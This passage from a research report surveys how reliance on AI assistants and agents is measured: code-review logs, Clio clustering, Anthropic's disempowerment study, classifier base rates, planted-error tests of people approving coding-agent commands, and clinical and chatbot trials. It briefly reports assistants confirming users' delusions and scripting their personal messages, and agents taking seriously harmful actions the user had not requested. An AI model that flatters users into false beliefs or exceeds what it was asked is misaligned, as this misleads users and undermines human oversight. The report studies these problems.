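However, the evidence doesn't suggest that reviewers trusted AI-written code more than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. The overall decline in checking seems to come mainly from a shortage of reviewers and the company's decision, late in the period, to send many changes through automatic approval.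 A large rise in reliance in usage logs can therefore come from management policy rather than individual habits.

The measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier one declined slightly. At the usage level of April 2026, reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. After an AI-written change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. Once the researchers adjusted for how busy authors were, they found no significant excess of fixes.

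As the researchers conclude, this counts against a sudden collapse in quality, but reverts are a weak measure of undetected errors. Someone has to notice a fault before they can revert the change that caused it, so less checking could lower the revert rate even as errors accumulate. AI-written pull requests were 6.7 points less likely to be reverts, which means they undid earlier work less often. This figure doesn't measure how often people undid the AI's changes. The test for bug fixes counts only fixes by the same author in the same repository (the store of code for a project), so it misses fixes made by other people or in other repositories.

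The extra reliance may be warranted if the skipped reviews used to catch few serious faults, or if the automated reviewers now catch them, but it may not be if the faults take a year to surface. Grading a random sample of the unreviewed changes and tracing later failures back to the changes that caused them would help to settle this. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other firms may see smaller effects.

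In its logs, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours to complete at the peak in 2025. The figure then fell, which could have misled a manager into thinking reviewers had caught up. But for pull requests that received a written human comment, it was still about 73 hours in 2026, above its earlier level of 63. The overall fall was a composition effect, because a larger share of pull requests received no such comment.

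Open-source projects show a related problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests in the AI projects of 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, and the rate for those with AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally, which suggests that a few very productive contributors account for it.

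The review rate can be calculated over all changes or averaged across contributors, and the better choice depends on the purpose. Suppose nine people each submit 10 AI-written changes, of which colleagues review 80%, and a tenth person submits 110, of which colleagues review half. Reviewers have looked at 63.5% of all changes, but the average contributor gets 77% reviewed. A team that wants to know whether review habits have slipped generally should use the 77% figure. The 63.5% figure is better for estimating how much unchecked code has entered the product, since a bug does the same damage whoever submitted it.

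## Machine classification of conversations at scale

Conversations can give more direct evidence of dependence than click logs or session counts. For example, a user might write that they can't choose a lunch without asking the assistant. Staff can't read millions of conversations, and most users wouldn't want them to, so some developers have language models read the conversations and show staff only counts and summaries. The main published results concern chat assistants, not agents.

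### From private conversations to aggregates

Anthropic used a system called Clio to apply this approach to millions of conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Other researchers had already built similar systems to group and summarise text. Clio first extracts attributes of each conversation, called facets. Software computes some of them directly, such as the number of turns. A language model produces others by answering questions such as what the user wanted done, with instructions to leave out private details. If a nurse asks for help with a complaint about a named manager, the facet might be "draft a workplace complaint".

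Clio then converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm groups the embeddings into clusters by assigning each one to the nearest cluster centre, moving each centre to the average of its members, and repeating until the clusters stop changing.

Next, a model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Another model removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information. Clio arranges the remaining clusters, often thousands of them, under a few dozen broad headings for staff to explore.

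Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It placed 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A check on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. Clio's privacy safeguards make leaks unlikely but do not provide a mathematical guarantee. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a developer could afford one every day.

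The minimum cluster size protects privacy by hiding rare behaviour. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy protection, gives 50 chats as an example minimum. Suppose an analyst samples a million conversations and a new habit appears in one of every 50,000. The sample then contains only 20 examples, which Clio discards if they form their own cluster. If they fall into a larger cluster, its title may not mention them. The analyst would need to sample 2.5 million conversations to expect 50 examples.

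The minimum number of accounts can hide habits shared across a whole organisation. If the minimum were 50, a habit shared only by the 30 employees of one firm would never appear, even if they had thousands of conversations.

When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate misuse, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can then trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic also ran Clio after the October 2024 launch of a Claude model that could operate a computer, to look for problems nobody had anticipated.

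Clusters are less useful for measuring change, because one behaviour can be spread over several clusters and a new run may divide it differently. To measure a trend, analysts need a model to classify every conversation by the same criterion.

### Three forms of disempowerment potential

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio and a set of classifiers to study 1,499,397 conversations from the consumer version of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat assistant, dated 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

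A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. It uses the analogy of a doctor, whose control over prescriptions creates this potential even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest.

| Form | What creates the potential | Severe example |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant could lead the user to false beliefs | It confirms a delusion about a government plot |
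| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the assistant | The user trusts only its ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve personal values | The user outsources many decisions in several areas of life |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as routine coding, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one none, mild, moderate or severe on all three forms. It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

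Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three forms, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Severe vulnerability was more common than any of these, at about 1 in 300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

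Most of the potential for reality distortion came from the assistant agreeing with what users already believed, and it rarely invented things outright. For action distortion, the assistant most often wrote a complete script, such as a message to a partner that the user seemed to send unchanged.

### Signs of dependence

The classifier's instructions define dependence mainly by what happens when the assistant is unavailable. Habitual checking or discomfort without it counts as mild, difficulty functioning as moderate, and inability to function as severe. Long conversations, frequent use and questions on many subjects do not count as dependence by themselves.

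Sharma and colleagues examined the signs of dependence in 3,850 conversations rated moderate or severe. Nearly all involved intensive use of the assistant for support, and compulsive use was common. Users also dismissed therapists or relatives as inadequate, wrote that only the assistant understood them, or became distressed about message limits. A smaller group asked permission for routine activities. In about a quarter of the conversations, the user's support from other people had collapsed.

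These proportions are rough because Claude coded the signs from 70 cluster summaries, each covering 55 conversations on average. A summary that mentions distress about message limits can add its whole cluster to the estimate, even though some of those conversations may not contain any.

The instructions also exclude heavy technical use without emotional dependence, so a programmer who accepts a thousand lines of code without reading them would be rated "none". The programmer probably wouldn't mention leaving the code unread either. The low rates for software development therefore don't show that programmers check the code they accept.

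### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. To study a longer period, Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which the company keeps for longer. They classified 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025, about 43,000 a month except in the incomplete final month. They used the same classifier for every month, so a change of classifier can't explain the trend.

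The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply after May 2025. The amplifying factors also became more common, especially vulnerability, which reached the moderate level in about 4% of rated conversations by November. The share with signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief reached about 1% in August and then partly declined.

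Part of the rise came from a change in the mix of topics. The six topics with the highest rates of disempowerment potential each grew as a share of the rated conversations, while software development's share fell. But the rates also rose within those six topics, so the changing mix of topics can't explain the whole rise. A changing mix of conversations within each topic might explain the rest. For example, conversations about relationships could have shifted from wedding speeches to break-ups.

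The rise roughly coincides with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to these models alone, because it developed over several months rather than at once. They suggest that a new model might also change who uses Claude, how those people behave and which of them give ratings.

The researchers also consider explanations that don't depend on the model. Users may have become more vulnerable, though they think this unlikely because they see no reason for vulnerability in the population to follow a clear trend. Users may have become more willing to disclose their troubles or ask for advice as they got used to Claude. More vulnerable people may also have started giving ratings.

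Better models could raise the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential by reducing other kinds of feedback. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 50 have disempowerment potential and 300 others are complaints about broken code. If a better model halves the complaints, users rate only 850 conversations and the share rises from 5% to 5.9%.

The ratings give this explanation limited support. The thumbs-up share rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, which is consistent with complaints becoming rarer. But it had already reached 81.5% by May 2025, so most of the improvement came before the sharp rise in disempowerment potential.

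It is also uncertain whether the trend extends to ordinary conversations. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, the researchers' screening model kept 21.6% for detailed analysis, about three times the 7.35% it kept of the ordinary conversations from December. Repeating the December sample a year later with the same classifier would give a better measure of change.

### Why ratings are a poor monitor

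Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three forms of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. A team that monitored ratings would therefore get no warning if such conversations became more common. Suppose users approve of 80% of ordinary conversations and 85% of those with disempowerment potential. If the second group grows from 5% to 10% of the total, overall approval rises from 80.25% to 80.5%, which would look like a slight improvement. Approval data misled OpenAI in a similar way before the GPT-4o update.

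Ratings fall when users recognise the harm. Users gave much lower approval than average to conversations in which they regretted an action they had taken because of the assistant. They gave higher approval than average to conversations in which they had adopted a false belief, presumably because most of them still believed it.

This doesn't prove that people prefer to be disempowered, because each rating applies to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. Sharma and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.92 between mental health conversations' monthly share of ratings and their monthly rate of disempowerment potential. This adds little evidence, because both rose over the same 14 months, and two rising series will correlate strongly whatever the cause.

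Replacing ratings with a preference model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer, did not solve the problem. The preference model chose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Its choices were about as likely to support disempowerment as answers picked at random. The model that graded the answers for disempowerment was inconsistent, so the test may have missed a small effect.

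### OpenAI's estimates of emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance covers signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users that October, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

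The estimate is worded more broadly than the definition, since someone can be strongly attached to a chatbot without neglecting anyone. Neither percentage is comparable with Anthropic's figures, which count conversations and use different criteria.

The percentage of users flagged depends on how many messages they send. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and a user is counted if any of their messages is flagged. Among people who send 100 messages a week, it would wrongly count about 0.1%. If they began sending 200, the figure would rise to about 0.2%, although nobody had become more attached.

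OpenAI also reported that its October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory replies in conversations involving emotional reliance by about 80%. The score on OpenAI's test of such conversations rose from 0.507 to 0.976. OpenAI built the test around cases its models were handling badly, so neither score is an estimate of the error rate in everyday use.

The company says its prevalence figures are initial estimates and that later figures may not be directly comparable, because its definitions and tools will change. Such changes matter more when the behaviour is rare.

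### The base-rate problem

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 shows real dependence, and a classifier flags 90% of these (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of the others unflagged (its specificity). In 100,000 conversations, it flags 90 of the 100 true cases and 999 of the other 99,900 conversations. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged conversations, about 8%, are true cases.

In general, if p is the prevalence, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the share of flagged conversations that are true cases is

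p·s / [p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c)].

OpenAI makes the same point with the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test for it may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A stricter classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real cases.

Because most flags are false, a small change in the classifier can outweigh a large change in behaviour.

| Per 100,000 conversations | True cases | True cases flagged | Others flagged | All flagged |
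|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Dependence doubles | 200 | 180 | 998 | 1,178 |
| Specificity falls from 99% to 98.5% | 100 | 90 | 1,499 | 1,589 |

The number of flags rises by only 8% when dependence doubles, but by 46% when specificity falls by half a percentage point and behaviour stays the same. A manager who saw only the last column would probably worry about the 46% rise rather than the real increase in dependence.

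Specificity can fall because the developer updates the classifying model or edits its instructions, and it can also change because users bring different conversations. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics and requests for help with résumés. With such a classifier, a surge in job applications in January would look like an increase in misuse.

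If f is the share of conversations flagged, analysts can estimate the true prevalence as

p = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

But this requires knowing the specificity very precisely. If the team in the example believes specificity is 99.1% when it is 99.0%, it will estimate 2.1 cases per 1,000, more than double the true figure. To measure specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 38,000 conversations that are not true cases.

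Sharma and colleagues checked their classifiers on 50 conversations, which one person labelled on all seven scales. Opus matched the person's rating exactly in 74% of the 350 judgements and was within one level in 96%. On a four-level scale, a one-level error can move a conversation between "mild", which the main figures leave out, and "moderate", which they include. The sample deliberately included extra severe cases, so it can't show how often the classifier would raise a false alarm in ordinary use.

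Their classification must be far more specific than the one in the example, since it rated only 0.076% of conversations severe for reality distortion, or about 1,140, all of them among the 110,233 that passed the screen. But if Opus wrongly rated just one in 200 of those 110,233 as severe, nearly half of the 1,140 severe ratings would be false. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error that rare. The screen also produces false negatives. In a test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

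A cheaper safeguard is to have people review a random sample of the flagged conversations each month. Multiplying the number flagged by the share they confirm estimates the number of true cases caught. In the table, this gives 90 both at the starting point and after specificity falls, so the false trend disappears. The calculation still assumes that sensitivity stays constant. The review also requires people to read private conversations, which Clio was designed to avoid.

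Reviewers may also disagree with one another. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time. A team can correct for a changed grader by rescoring old conversations, but only if it has kept them.

### What transcripts leave out

Sharma and colleagues classified each conversation separately, without tracking users across them. Someone who asks for advice once a week in January and every hour by June may leave hundreds of transcripts that each look harmless. OpenAI describes a similar difficulty in detecting risks of self-harm and harm to others, because the signs may be spread over many messages and become clear only with time.

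A conversation with high potential for harm may not lead to any. A user who asks for a complete message to a former partner may know what they want to say and merely dislike writing. The researchers looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or actions based on false beliefs. They found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%, but no actual distortion of value judgements.

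The researchers regard these figures as a probable lower bound, because people who regret following the assistant's advice may never return to say so. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false alarms could also inflate the figures. The researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to check these classifiers against.

A transcript usually doesn't show what happens after the conversation. It may contain a resignation letter but not show whether the user sent it, changed it or was glad to have left the job. Researchers can ask about these outcomes if they recruit people and follow them, as OpenAI and MIT did in a month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users reported by The New York Times.

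Business use is largely missing from this evidence. The published Clio results exclude Anthropic's business customers and everyone who builds on its API, and the disempowerment study covers only consumer chats. Many agents that handle invoices, code or customer orders for companies therefore fall outside both samples.

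## Experiments: planted errors, random assignment and withdrawal

Logs and transcripts record what users did with an agent's output but rarely whether it was correct, so they can't show whether users should have relied on it. If 3% of requested actions were harmful, for example, Claude Code's 97% approval rate could come from a perfect reviewer or from one who catches only 14% of the harmful actions and wrongly rejects 2.7% of the harmless ones. The second reviewer would approve about 26 harmful actions per 1,000 requests.

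Researchers can tell the two apart by controlling something that a log only records. They can plant errors in known places, choose at random who gets the agent, or take it away and see how people manage without it.

### Planted errors

Airport security has long used a version of this method. Many X-ray machines occasionally add a fake image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real bag, then display a message saying it was a test. The airport can then measure how often each screener catches threats, which it couldn't do with ordinary luggage because real bombs are so rare.

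The hit rate is the share of bad items that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good items they flag. A test needs to measure both, because a reviewer who flags every item has a perfect hit rate but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

A hit rate can fall because reviewers have become worse at telling bad items from good ones, or because they have become less willing to object to anything. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure of discrimination,

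d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. When d′ is zero, the reviewer flags bad items no more often than good ones.

In August 2026, when Anthropic announced a new default for Claude Code, it also reported a planted-error test of people supervising a coding agent. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

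The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%, with a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points). They caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is measured across different people. Only long sessions have a 51st request, and testers who click quickly may be more likely to reach it. If so, part of the fall comes from differences between the testers (a composition effect). Comparing early and late placements only among testers who passed 50 requests would remove this effect.

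Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate, so we can't tell from the test why the hit rate was lower later on. If testers wrongly rejected 4% of harmless requests both early in a session and after 50 requests, d′ would have fallen from 0.8 to 0.1, meaning they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If false alarms instead fell from 4% to 0.7%, d′ would have stayed at 0.8, and the testers would only have become more reluctant to object. A clearer warning might help in the first case, while fewer requests might work better in the second.

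The company has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, used the test to justify replacing human approval with an automated check, and promotes the higher output of customers who use that check in the same announcement. The setting could also have biased the figure in either direction. Testers had little to lose if a stranger's files vanished, so they may have been less careful than a project's owner, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Even if owners caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve about 59% of them.

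Because every planted command is known, the test can also show whether two kinds of check catch the same errors. The automated check blocked 937 of the commands and missed 116. Testers caught 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it missed, probably because some commands are harder for both to recognise. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

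Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. The difference is in the same direction as in the planted-command results, but this comparison is observational, because users largely chose how to supervise the agent. In addition, a model graded the harm, and the sample includes only flagged sessions.

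A low hit rate doesn't by itself show that users are wrong to approve requests without looking. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and a five-second glance catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Glancing at every request then saves time overall only if a dangerous command that gets through takes more than about 102 hours to repair. For a 20-second read that catches 90%, the threshold is about 62 hours. It is lower because the read takes four times as long as a glance but catches more than six times as many dangerous commands. If the damage would take 80 hours to repair, the user should read requests properly, because glancing at them would take more time than it saves.

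### Planting errors at work

A planted-error test takes far less labour than a search for real errors, which can require examining tens of thousands of actions to detect a small rise. Detecting a fall in reviewers' hit rate from 60% to 50% takes about 384 planted errors in each period. A bank with 300 programmers could reach that number by giving each of them two per period, although repeated tests of the same person provide somewhat less information than the sample-size formula assumes.

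The hit rate doesn't show how many errors the agent makes, but software engineers have a way of estimating this called error seeding. If reviewers find n real errors and s of the S errors planted among them, the estimated number of real errors is

n × S / s.

Suppose reviewers find 30 real errors and 12 of 20 planted ones. They have found 60% of the planted errors, so the 30 real ones are probably about 60% of all the real errors. That gives about 50 real errors, of which about 20 remain undetected.

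The estimate depends on planted errors being as hard to find as real ones. People tend to plant mistakes they can think of, such as a deleted file or a wrong total, whereas an agent's real mistake may be misunderstanding what the customer wanted. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones. If they find 30 real errors, the team will estimate that there were 50 and 20 remain, when there were actually 100 and 70 remain. A team can reduce this problem by planting mistakes that the agent made before and that people discovered late.

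Planting errors also changes the behaviour it measures. People tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones, so reviewers who see more errors may become better at catching them. If an agent makes one error in every 100 actions, planting one more doubles the rate. The share of errors reviewers catch may therefore be higher than it would be without planted errors, especially if they learn about each planted error afterwards, as airport screeners do. For an airport, the extra alertness is part of the benefit. A team that mainly wants an accurate measurement can plant fewer errors and delay the feedback.

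The planted error must also cause no damage if it goes unnoticed. Anthropic changed only the words that testers saw. If a bug is planted in real code, someone must remove it before release, even if the reviewer approves the code.

### Random access: alerts in Nairobi clinics

Experiments can plant errors to measure how well people check, or randomly assign access to a tool to measure its effect on their work. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave a random half of the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult, which reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red alert. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they make all the decisions, so the tool is an adviser, not an agent. The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025.

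For clinicians without access, AI Consult ran in shadow mode, logging its alerts without showing them. These clinicians served as the comparison group, since researchers knew which warnings each would have received.

In that comparison, the alerts had little effect at first. About 45% of visits by clinicians with access started with a red alert, and 35% to 40% ended with one unresolved. A similar drop occurred among clinicians who saw no alerts, perhaps because clinicians complete their notes with or without them.

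Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so clinicians were relying on the tool too little (underreliance) and ignoring advice that deserved attention. Penda made the tool faster, arranged coaching by colleagues, and showed each clinician their rate of unresolved red alerts and their rank among their peers. The rate then fell to 20% of visits, while it stayed at 40% in the comparison group. However, it rose again towards the end among the 10% of clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved.

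To find out whether care had improved, 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had access. From March, when the coaching began, clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, and the margin of error included zero.

Penda's report attributes some of the improvement to the coaching. The study randomised who had access, but not when coaching started, so faster software or growing familiarity with it could also explain the improvement. The difference between the 4% and 13% reductions is also just short of statistical significance.

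The physicians' ratings also help to show how much clinicians should have relied on the alerts. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert, 54% that ended with yellow and 34% that ended with green. A red alert was usually worth checking, but a clinician who took green to mean there was no error would have relied on it too much. These percentages are uncertain because physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error.

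The share of visits that started with a red alert also fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with access, but not in the comparison group. Penda's report suggests that the clinicians with access had learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool flagged them. They may also have learned which wording keeps the tool from turning red. Like the tool, the physicians judged the written record, so their ratings can't fully rule this out. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not significant.

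Switching a random half of the assisted clinicians back to shadow mode would help to test the claim about learning. If their visits kept starting with fewer red alerts, they would have retained what they had learned from the tool, but independent observers would still need to check whether care had improved or only the clinicians' wording. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model ran the tool, funded the study and helped to analyse and write it.

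### Two month-long chatbot trials

Two large trials randomised chatbot features to study emotional reliance. Neither involved an agent that takes actions, but both show what researchers can learn from a month of repeated use.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT. Each participant used one of nine versions of the task. Each version paired text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with one type of conversation, which was personal, non-personal or open-ended. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

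The March 2025 version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reported effects of the assigned conditions, but the revised version reports no significant effects. The trial found no clear difference between the particular ways of using a chatbot that it compared. Because everyone in the trial had a chatbot, this result doesn't show that chatbots have no effect on loneliness.

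The experiment could also have missed small differences. With about 327 people for each type of voice or text, a simple comparison of two types has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

Participants who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their assigned condition. They chose how much to use it rather than being randomly assigned an amount, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes the same difficulty. When someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the person may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both.

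Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, fixed the amount of use and varied the chatbot's manner. They asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the model warmer or colder by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to its internal calculations. A multiplier set the strength at one of five levels between −1 (coldest) and +1 (warmest). They also randomised the topic (personal matters or UK policy) and whether the chatbot could use past conversations.

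At first, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. An A/B test that ended in the first week would have overstated the lasting appeal of warmth. Helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly between warm and cold versions.

Attachment changed differently over the month. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it grew, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Self-reported reliance, which meant wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot, acting on its advice or using its information, was 2.7 points higher with the warm versions. The topic made a larger difference to reliance, as people who discussed personal matters scored 7 points higher in the first week than those who discussed policy, and 10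 points higher in the fourth.

The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with the cold ones. For emotional health, the estimate was zero with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average effect. Everyone had a chatbot, as in the OpenAI and MIT trial, so the randomised comparison cannot show how having one affects health.

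The researchers also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. They classified 23% of participants this way and estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version rather than a cold one, one more would show this pattern. The evidence for that estimate is fairly weak, because it comes from a one-sided test with a p-value of 0.025.

Because people may misreport their attachment, Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural test. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. In a separate group who had used a chatbot only once, a month earlier, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high (roughly 28% did so). People were not randomly assigned to these two groups, so the month of use may not have caused the difference. Within the main trial, the proportion who said goodbye did not differ significantly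 on average between warm and cold versions.

Neither trial established whether people relied too much on the chatbot, because someone who acts on more of its advice may be acting on more good advice. A future trial could give half the participants a harmless piece of wrong advice in the first week and give the rest the same advice in the fourth week. If more people accepted it in the fourth week, participants would have become less careful, at least about that kind of advice.

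### Taking the tool away

A withdrawal test measures how well people work without a tool they have got used to. The skill they retain matters when the tool fails and when they have to catch its mistakes. Worse performance without the tool shows how much would go wrong if it were unavailable, but it doesn't prove overreliance. Few people would call an accountant overreliant for adding more slowly without a spreadsheet.

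The most discussed example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of four centres in Poland that had introduced such software. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The software remained in routine use for other patients, so the study tested unassisted work rather than permanent withdrawal.

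Before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The comparison was not randomised, so the fall in detection might be due to differences between the patients, the season, or something else that changed over those six months. The interval for the raw fall also matches one calculated as if all 1,443 colonoscopies were independent. Only 19 doctors performed them, so the real uncertainty is larger if some doctors changed much more than others.

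Later papers disagree somewhat about how strong this evidence is. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 comment, urges caution but accepts that AI may change how doctors behave. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, treats the result as emerging evidence that skills may decline. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it an early signal and reports finding no other study with direct evidence.

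*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a fuller withdrawal trial at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was whether the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more.

| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
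|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more with AI. After the AI was withdrawn, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, so the trial found neither lasting learning nor loss of skill.

The adjusted odds were only 3% higher than at the start, so the 36.3% may not mean that any of the benefit lasted. Patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors found fewer polyps, made up 26% of the less experienced doctors' patients in the first phase and 15% in the last. The division of work among the doctors also changed, and three of the seven performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. If each doctor counts equally, the average rate fell slightly, from 31.8% to 30.1%.

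The Norwegian result does not directly contradict the Polish one. In the Norwegian study, experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the AI was removed than at the start, with a 95% interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. This overlaps with the Polish interval, which runs from 47% to 11% lower. The difference between the estimates is not quite statistically significant, and the two studies counted slightly different things.

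The software also seems to have made little difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. If they mostly ignored it, there would be little reason to expect their skills to fade. A withdrawal test is more informative when the first phases show that people's work changed when they had the tool.

Pedersen and colleagues used a fixed order, so they could not fully separate the effect of removing the software from that of two years of ordinary experience. Less experienced doctors would normally improve over that time, which could hide a loss of skill. Removing the software on random dates and following some doctors who never had it would deal with this, but would require more than the 13 doctors who took part.

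### When people will not work without the agent

Withdrawal tests and randomly assigned access both need people willing to work without the tool. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found such people increasingly hard to find when it studied programmers.

In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, the developer first estimated how long it would take without AI, and the task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools.

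If T is the time taken, E is the developer's estimate, and A is 1 when AI is allowed and 0 when it isn't, an analyst can fit

ln T = a + b·ln E + g·A.

The estimate E accounts for much of the difference between long and short tasks, which makes the effect of AI easier to detect. AI multiplies the time by eᵍ. In the trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), so g ≈ 0.17.

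By 2026 those tools were old, and METR had run a follow-up. According to Dubach, it covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time and new recruits an estimated 4% less. The intervals for both estimates extended to a 9% slowdown.

METR (2026) concluded that the results were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI. More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several agents at once, so it was hard to tell how long they had spent on each task.

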